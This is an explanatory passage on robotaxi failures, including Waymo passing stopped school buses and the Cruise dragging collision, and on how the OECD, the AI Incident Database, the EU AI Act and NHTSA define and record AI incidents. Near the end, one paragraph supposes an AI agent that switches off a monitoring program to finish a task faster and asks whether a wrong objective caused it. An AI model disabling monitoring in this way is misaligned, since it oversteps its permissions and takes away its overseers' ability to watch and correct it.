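On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. The road had no central divider, so traffic in both directions had to stop. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, the question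 "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car went by. The worker answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past the bus, followed by another car. Nobody was hurt.

The worker was not solely to blame, even though the car had done the right thing until it received the answer. The worker was part of the system that Waymo had put on the road. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter sent to Waymo about six weeks earlier, defines the system under investigation to include anything "on or off the vehicle" that contributes to the automated driving. NHTSA also asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance around school buses. SAE International's terminology supports this view because it treats remote assistance as information or advice. The automated driving system is still doing the driving under that definition, and it decides what to do with the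 advice.

A simple calculation shows why a single "No" may not be enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the car's own sensors give a 95% chance that the bus has active signals, and that remote workers answer such questions wrongly 5% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95} = 0.5.$$

A car that treated the answer as one more piece of evidence would still estimate about an even chance that children were boarding, and should keep waiting. If it treats the answer as final, one person's mistake can cause it to pass the bus. The NTSB has not established why the worker answered wrongly or how the car weighed the answer. The picture on the worker's screen may have been unclear, for example, in which case a different worker might have made the same mistake.

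The behaviour behind Waymo's December recall was also different from this, because the software determined by itself that the car was in the way. Even if an update corrected the priority perfectly, the car could still act on bad advice.

### Did the fix work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy was adequate. The agency found that most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished updating its cars, Claims Journal reported. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's response that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March.

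Neither statement settles the matter. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the update, and the period afterwards was much longer. If there had been 20 incidents in the first two months and 25 in the next eight months of school, most would have come after the update, even though the monthly rate had fallen by more than two-thirds. The fleet may also have driven more miles in the later period. But citations are a poor count of violations, because they depend on someone seeing the car or on the bus having a camera, and many districts have none.

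The later incidents show that the update did not stop the violations altogether. The school district had already made the same complaint about an earlier update before the recall. It counted five incidents in November 2025 after that earlier update, according to *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026).

### Breaking the law without hurting anyone

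As far as Waymo and the agencies have reported, no child was injured in any of these incidents, so they were not accidents under the 2016 definition. They are still failures in the broad sense, which covers harm to somebody's *objectives*. The law is meant to let children cross in front of a bus without having to judge whether each car will stop. A robotaxi that drives through defeats this purpose even if the road happens to be clear. It also defeats Waymo's own objective, since the company says it wants its cars to obey the law and treated the behaviour as something to correct.

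An engineer could reach the same answer without considering harm, because stopping for a school bus is a required function and the cars did not perform it.

What local drivers do is a strange baseline for a law that exists because people break it. By that baseline, the robotaxi on East Oltorf Street did nothing unusual, since five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers. But one street on one morning is no basis for comparing rates. Waymo has maintained that its cars were better than people around school buses, whereas Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimates that they committed perhaps ten times as many violations.

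A reader of Koopman's post objected that a fleet that saves many lives overall may be worth having even if it does worse in a few rare situations. As with the cargo-bike collision, that is a good reason to keep the robotaxis but not to leave a known defect unfixed. Repeated violations are more worrying in a fleet than in a person. Koopman mentions that only about 2% of the human drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras offended again, whereas a ticket for one robotaxi changes nothing until the company corrects the software.

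Waymo both designed and deployed the system, so it was responsible for the wrong priority and for the way the system used remote advice. It also decided to keep the cars on the road while the violations continued. Koopman lists other options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars during school hours or using bus-tracking software to avoid the stops. Waymo may have sincerely believed that each update had solved the problem, so it would be unfair to say that it accepted the violations as the hypothetical braking team accepted its extra injuries. That excuse becomes weaker with every update that doesn't work. Koopman also faults the state, because a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence, and Texas had no comparable penalty for a fleet.

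### What decided each case

| Case | Question | Classification | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla at Williston | Misuse or bad specification? | Both | Tesla had foreseen inattentive drivers and could feasibly have limited the misuse |
| Cruise in San Francisco | Wrong rule or misjudged situation? | Both | The car misjudged where the woman was, and the rule let it move despite that uncertainty |
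| Waymo's recalled software | Is it a failure if nobody is hurt? | Yes, in the broad sense | The cars defeated the purpose of a safety law that Waymo also meant them to obey |
| Waymo in Austin, 12 January | The car's failure or the worker's? | A failure of the whole system | Waymo's design let one wrong answer send a correctly stopped car past the bus |

The Cruise and Waymo cases also share a more specific cause. In each, a car that had rightly stopped started moving again because its designers wanted it to keep out of other people's way. That aim is sensible, but moving is much harder to undo than waiting, so a stopped car needs better evidence to move than to stay where it is.

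## How incident databases and regulators classify the cases

When a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, NHTSA found out from a news report. The agency has a standing order that requires companies to report crashes, but the car hadn't hit anything, so the order didn't apply. Every database and regulator has to decide in advance which events to collect, and those choices affect which failures outsiders can study. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of "incident" as of July 2025. It used one that covers near misses as well as harm, while others treat the two separately.

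### Four sets of rules

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, distinguishes actual from potential harm. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm can be to people's health, to critical infrastructure, to human rights and other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" an incident.

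Perset and Aranda count harm as an AI incident whether or not it was intended. Their definition includes deliberate misuse, so the patrol car breaking a trespasser's leg is an AI incident, though it isn't an accident in the 2016 sense. The system doesn't have to malfunction either. Financial loss to an organisation counts as harm to property, which covers Air Canada's payment to Moffatt. The definition also includes the word "development", so it covers harm from building a system, as Raji and Dobbe wanted.

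Hazards include near misses and "elements of the design, training, and operating context" of a system. The flat speeding penalty could therefore have been a hazard as soon as somebody wrote it, before any car had used it. The word "plausibly" is the weak point of the definition, because Perset and Aranda don't say how likely the harm has to be.

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of news reports and other documents about harm from AI. Its editors follow Atherton and McGregor's (2026) *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, which defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated". To decide whether a system was implicated, editors apply a but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They don't rule on whether the allegation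 is true. The system need not be the main cause, and malicious use counts as well as accidents.

This resembles the test that didn't work well for Batman's heart attack and the cannonball. The phrase "in much the same way" probably avoids that problem, since dying of a heart attack is not much like being hit by a cannonball.

A risk without an event counts as an "issue" rather than an incident. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explain in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that a backlog of reports about such risks had built up because they didn't meet the database's entry rule.

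The European Union's AI Act uses a narrower term, "serious incident", in its reporting clause, *Article 73*. The term covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It doesn't have to know which part went wrong before it reports.

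The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect a few days earlier postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Until then, the duty to report serious incidents will probably have little effect. When the Forum wrote, the European Commission had not yet published its final guidance on such incidents.

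From December 2027, a discriminatory résumé-screening tool could lead to a report under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act. A robotaxi that killed someone would not fall under that article even in 2028, because the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies only a few of the Act's articles to products such as motor vehicles, which have their own approval rules. In *Impact of the EU's AI Act proposal on automated and autonomous vehicles*, Bird & Bird expected some of the Act's requirements to apply to cars later, through those rules.

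In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. Companies must report a crash within five days if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or any vehicle involved struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing. Less severe crashes involving these systems go into a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

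For a crash to be reportable, the driving system must have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. A company therefore can't leave out a crash because its software handed back control two seconds before the impact. It also can't wait until it has checked the facts, since an allegation is enough to start the reporting period. Under the EU's rule, by contrast, the provider first judges whether its system had anything to do with the harm.

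A company's duty to report a crash to NHTSA doesn't depend on intention, cause or fault, with one small exception. If the damage is $1,000 or less, the company must report the crash only if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or object. A robotaxi that puts a small dent in a parked car therefore goes into the monthly report.

| Rule | Does intention matter? | What link to the AI system? | Is harm necessary? | Does a near miss count? |
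|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | No | It directly or indirectly led to the harm | Yes | No |
| OECD hazard | No | It could plausibly lead to harm | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | No | The harm would probably not have happened without it | Harm or near harm, at least alleged | Yes, if something outside the system prevented the harm |
| EU serious incident | No | A causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one | Yes, and usually serious | No |
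| US crash order | No | It was engaged within 30 seconds of the crash | Yes, at least alleged | No |

The girl struck by a Waymo car in Santa Monica had minor injuries. The collision is an incident under the OECD's definition and belongs in the database. Waymo had five days to report it because the car had struck a pedestrian. It would probably not be a serious incident under the EU's definition, even if Article 73 covered cars.

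Editors can still record intention after admitting an event. One classification scheme in the AI Incident Database has a field for it, which lists 72 incidents as accidents, 24 as unclear and 4 as "deliberate or expected". That last label covers both the engineers who accepted one extra injury per ten million kilometres, who expected harm, and the firm with the patrol car, which wanted it. An editor coding the Uber crash would also have to decide whether a predictable death can be an accident.

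### A stopped robotaxi in Phoenix

The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* summarizes local stations' reports of a crash in Phoenix, Arizona, at about 11:15 a.m. on 16 November 2026. An oncoming SUV hit one of the stopped robotaxis and pushed it sideways into the other. Three people went to hospital, and the SUV driver was in critical condition. Police said speed may have been a factor and were still investigating.

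On this account, it is hard to see what the robotaxis should have done differently. No feasible design change would obviously have helped, so the crash doesn't count as a failure of the cars in either the narrow or the broad sense. It is still reportable if the driving system was engaged, as it presumably was, because there was an impact and people went to hospital. If Waymo learned of the crash the same day, it had until 21 November to report it.

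The database's guide supports two conflicting answers. Its section on driving says a collision is ordinarily an incident, and a table of examples classifies any specific collision involving an automated driving system the same way. The but-for test suggests this crash is not an incident, because the SUV would presumably have hit any car waiting at that light. It would also be odd to say that a car standing still at a junction did anything to "lead to" a crash, as the OECD's wording requires.

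Companies have complained about the definition of a crash. Marsh (2026), chief executive of Robo Shepherd, wrote in *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* that it covers "many events manufacturers cannot influence", and mentioned stationary vehicles. His objection to the word "crash" is reasonable, since headlines about a company's crash count seldom include how many of the crashes happened to parked cars.

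Still, the wide rule seems right for collecting data. If companies could leave out crashes they considered blameless, they would be judging themselves. Some crashes that look blameless also matter. A robotaxi that brakes sharply for no reason may be hit from behind many times, and each time the other driver will look responsible. Jang could check for such a pattern only because the records included crashes in which driverless cars were hit. The crashes have to be sorted after they are reported, as Teoh and colleagues did with the federal reports.

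### A near miss with a bad specification

Suppose a robotaxi's designers set the penalty for passing close to cyclists far too low, and the planner chooses a path that would clip a cyclist's handlebar. A separate layer of software, which checks every path against fixed limits, rejects the path and brakes, and the cyclist rides on without noticing.

NHTSA's order doesn't cover the event because there was no impact, and the event isn't a serious incident under the EU's definition. Atherton and McGregor would usually leave it out as well. They count an event as a near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the injury, such as a worker who cuts the power to a dangerous robot. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down doesn't normally qualify. Only the OECD has a category for the event, which it would class as a hazard, but nobody outside the company would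 know that it had happened.

Excluding built-in safeguards makes sense because robotaxis brake for people all day, and a database that recorded every success would be useless. But if another component has to overrule the planner to make the car brake for a cyclist, the planner has made a mistake. In this example the mistake is in the specification, and it will recur with every cyclist in a similar position until the checking layer misses one. Companies could log these overrides and report how often they happen, even if no single one belongs in a database.

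Luck hides faults in the same way. Take the robotaxi that mistook a reflection for a lane marking and drifted into the empty oncoming lane. Suppose that the lane is occupied on one such occasion in 500, and that a drift into an occupied lane always causes a crash. The chance that a fleet drifts 200 times without a crash is

$$\left(\frac{499}{500}\right)^{200} \approx 0.67.$$

So after 200 dangerous mistakes, there is about a two-in-three chance that the company has nothing to report.

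The school-bus cases are an exception because the buses had cameras and the school district complained. The violations apparently hurt nobody, so the OECD would probably call each one a "hazard". The database's guide lists unsafe manoeuvres among the driving events that ordinarily count as incidents, though it is less clear what outside factor prevented the harm. NHTSA could investigate because its order leaves it free to consider "non-crash incidents" from other sources, but this helps only when somebody outside the company sees the car.

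According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), one aim of reporting is an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. The EU's definition doesn't fit this aim well, because waiting for a death or a serious injury makes the warning late.

### Goals, methods and failures

None of these rules requires anyone to identify which part of a system was at fault. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, tried to add that information to the AI Incident Database. ("Open source" here means that the reports are public, not the software.) They use three linked lists of tags for the system's goal (such as "Translation"), its method (such as "Transformer Neural Network") and the technical fault that led to the harm (such as "Distributional Bias"). Annotators can add new tags.

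The reports nearly always reveal the goal, sometimes the method and seldom the cause, so annotators work from the known to the unknown:

1. Read the reports and tag the system's goal.
2. Find earlier incidents with the same goal, and see which methods those systems used.
3. Ask what experts know about systems of this kind.
4. Infer the likely methods from all of this.
5. Add earlier incidents that involved the same methods.
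6. Infer the likely causes of failure, using the causes that annotators assigned to those incidents.

Annotators mark each tag as either "known", meaning they are nearly certain, or "potential", meaning they are more confident than not. They link each tag to the passages that support it and add a comment explaining their reasoning, so that others can check it.

The Cruise collision of October 2023 is a good test because the public first heard an incomplete account. An annotator working the next day from the company's statements to the press could easily record automated driving as a known goal. Earlier incidents with that goal include the Uber crash. Experts would say that such cars generally use neural networks to interpret camera and lidar data, so the annotator would record those methods as potential. A search for incidents with similar methods might then turn up the Tesla crash at Williston,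 where the car didn't detect a trailer.

The annotator would reasonably list the cause as trouble detecting or tracking a person, marked as potential. That would have been partly right, but the annotator would have had no reason to suspect the rule for pulling over after a collision. Cruise had left the dragging out of its statements, so the car seemed to have braked, hit the woman and stopped. Exponent's report in January 2024 supplied the missing details, so the annotator could then mark three causes as known: the software misclassified the impact, lost track of the woman's position, and followed a rule that let the car move.

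Pittaras and McGregor had annotated 41 incidents when they published, about 12% of the database at the time. They assigned an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes to each. Of all the tags, 48.68% were known and the rest potential. These figures flatter the method a little, because goals are the easy part. If every goal was known, simple arithmetic leaves

$$\frac{0.4868 \times 7.41 - 1.20}{2.43 + 3.78} \approx 0.39,$$

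where 7.41 is the average number of tags per incident. So only about 39% of the methods and causes were known, and the share for causes alone was probably lower still.

Annotators may treat a guess about one incident as evidence about the next. If they tag five robotaxi crashes with "potential" perception faults, whoever annotates the sixth will find five precedents, none of them confirmed. The comments and linked passages reduce this risk only if people read them.

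It is also unclear how often two experts would choose the same causes, because Pittaras and McGregor left minimum standards for agreement to later versions of the data. Sources differ even on simpler facts, such as who counts as a deployer. The database lists the hackers who took over Instagram accounts as deployers of Meta's support assistant, whereas Allmendinger and colleagues counted only organisations that had provided or deployed the system themselves.

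An MIT tool now takes the inference further by using a language model to read the database's reports and list possible causes. It can cover far more incidents than a panel of experts. But it relies on the same reports, so on the morning after the Cruise collision it would have had no more information about the dragging than those reports contained.

### Inferring a wrong objective from outside

A press report usually describes what a system did on one occasion. That is rarely enough to identify a wrong objective, because a wrong cost and a wrong probability can produce the same behaviour, as in the braking rule example.

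Outsiders can judge a case better when someone publishes details of how the system was designed. Obermeyer and colleagues could show that the health-care algorithm had the wrong target because they knew what its makers had trained it to predict. Waymo's recall filing described the order of priorities that sent its cars past school buses. For this reason, Atherton and McGregor prefer to base entries on regulators' notices, court filings and recall reports, if ordinary readers can obtain and understand them. They also warn that such documents can be "self-protective about responsibility". A company may find it less embarrassing to report a perception error than a penalty it set too low in the system's objective.

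When a system repeatedly and skilfully does something nobody wants, a wrong objective becomes more likely, as with the boat that circled to collect points. The robotaxis that blocked fire crews in San Francisco seem to have been good at stopping without hitting anything, and they did it dozens of times. But they may simply have failed to recognise that a fire engine needed to get past, so "potential" would be the right mark for a wrong objective here.

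The same difficulty arises with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. Suppose a company tells an agent to finish a job quickly, and the agent switches off a monitoring program that was slowing it down. Perhaps its training rewarded finished jobs and did not penalize disabling a monitor, which would be a wrong objective. Or perhaps the objective was sound, but the agent had learned badly which actions its instructions allowed. Outsiders have only the company's description, and they may not get even that, since Atherton and McGregor normally exclude errors confined to testing. The same fault would be an incident if it occurred on a customer's network and caused damage.

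Tallies of causes in these databases will probably undercount wrong objectives. When a car fails to detect a cyclist and hits them, the event has a date, a place and a victim. An algorithm with a bad target may leave thousands of people slightly worse off without their knowing. Atherton and McGregor classify a statistical disparity without identifiable events as an issue, not an incident. They do allow for cases where an identifiable group was subject to a consequential decision, so the health-care algorithm could qualify as an incident. But the harm could be recorded only after someone had compared the records of nearly 50,000 patients.
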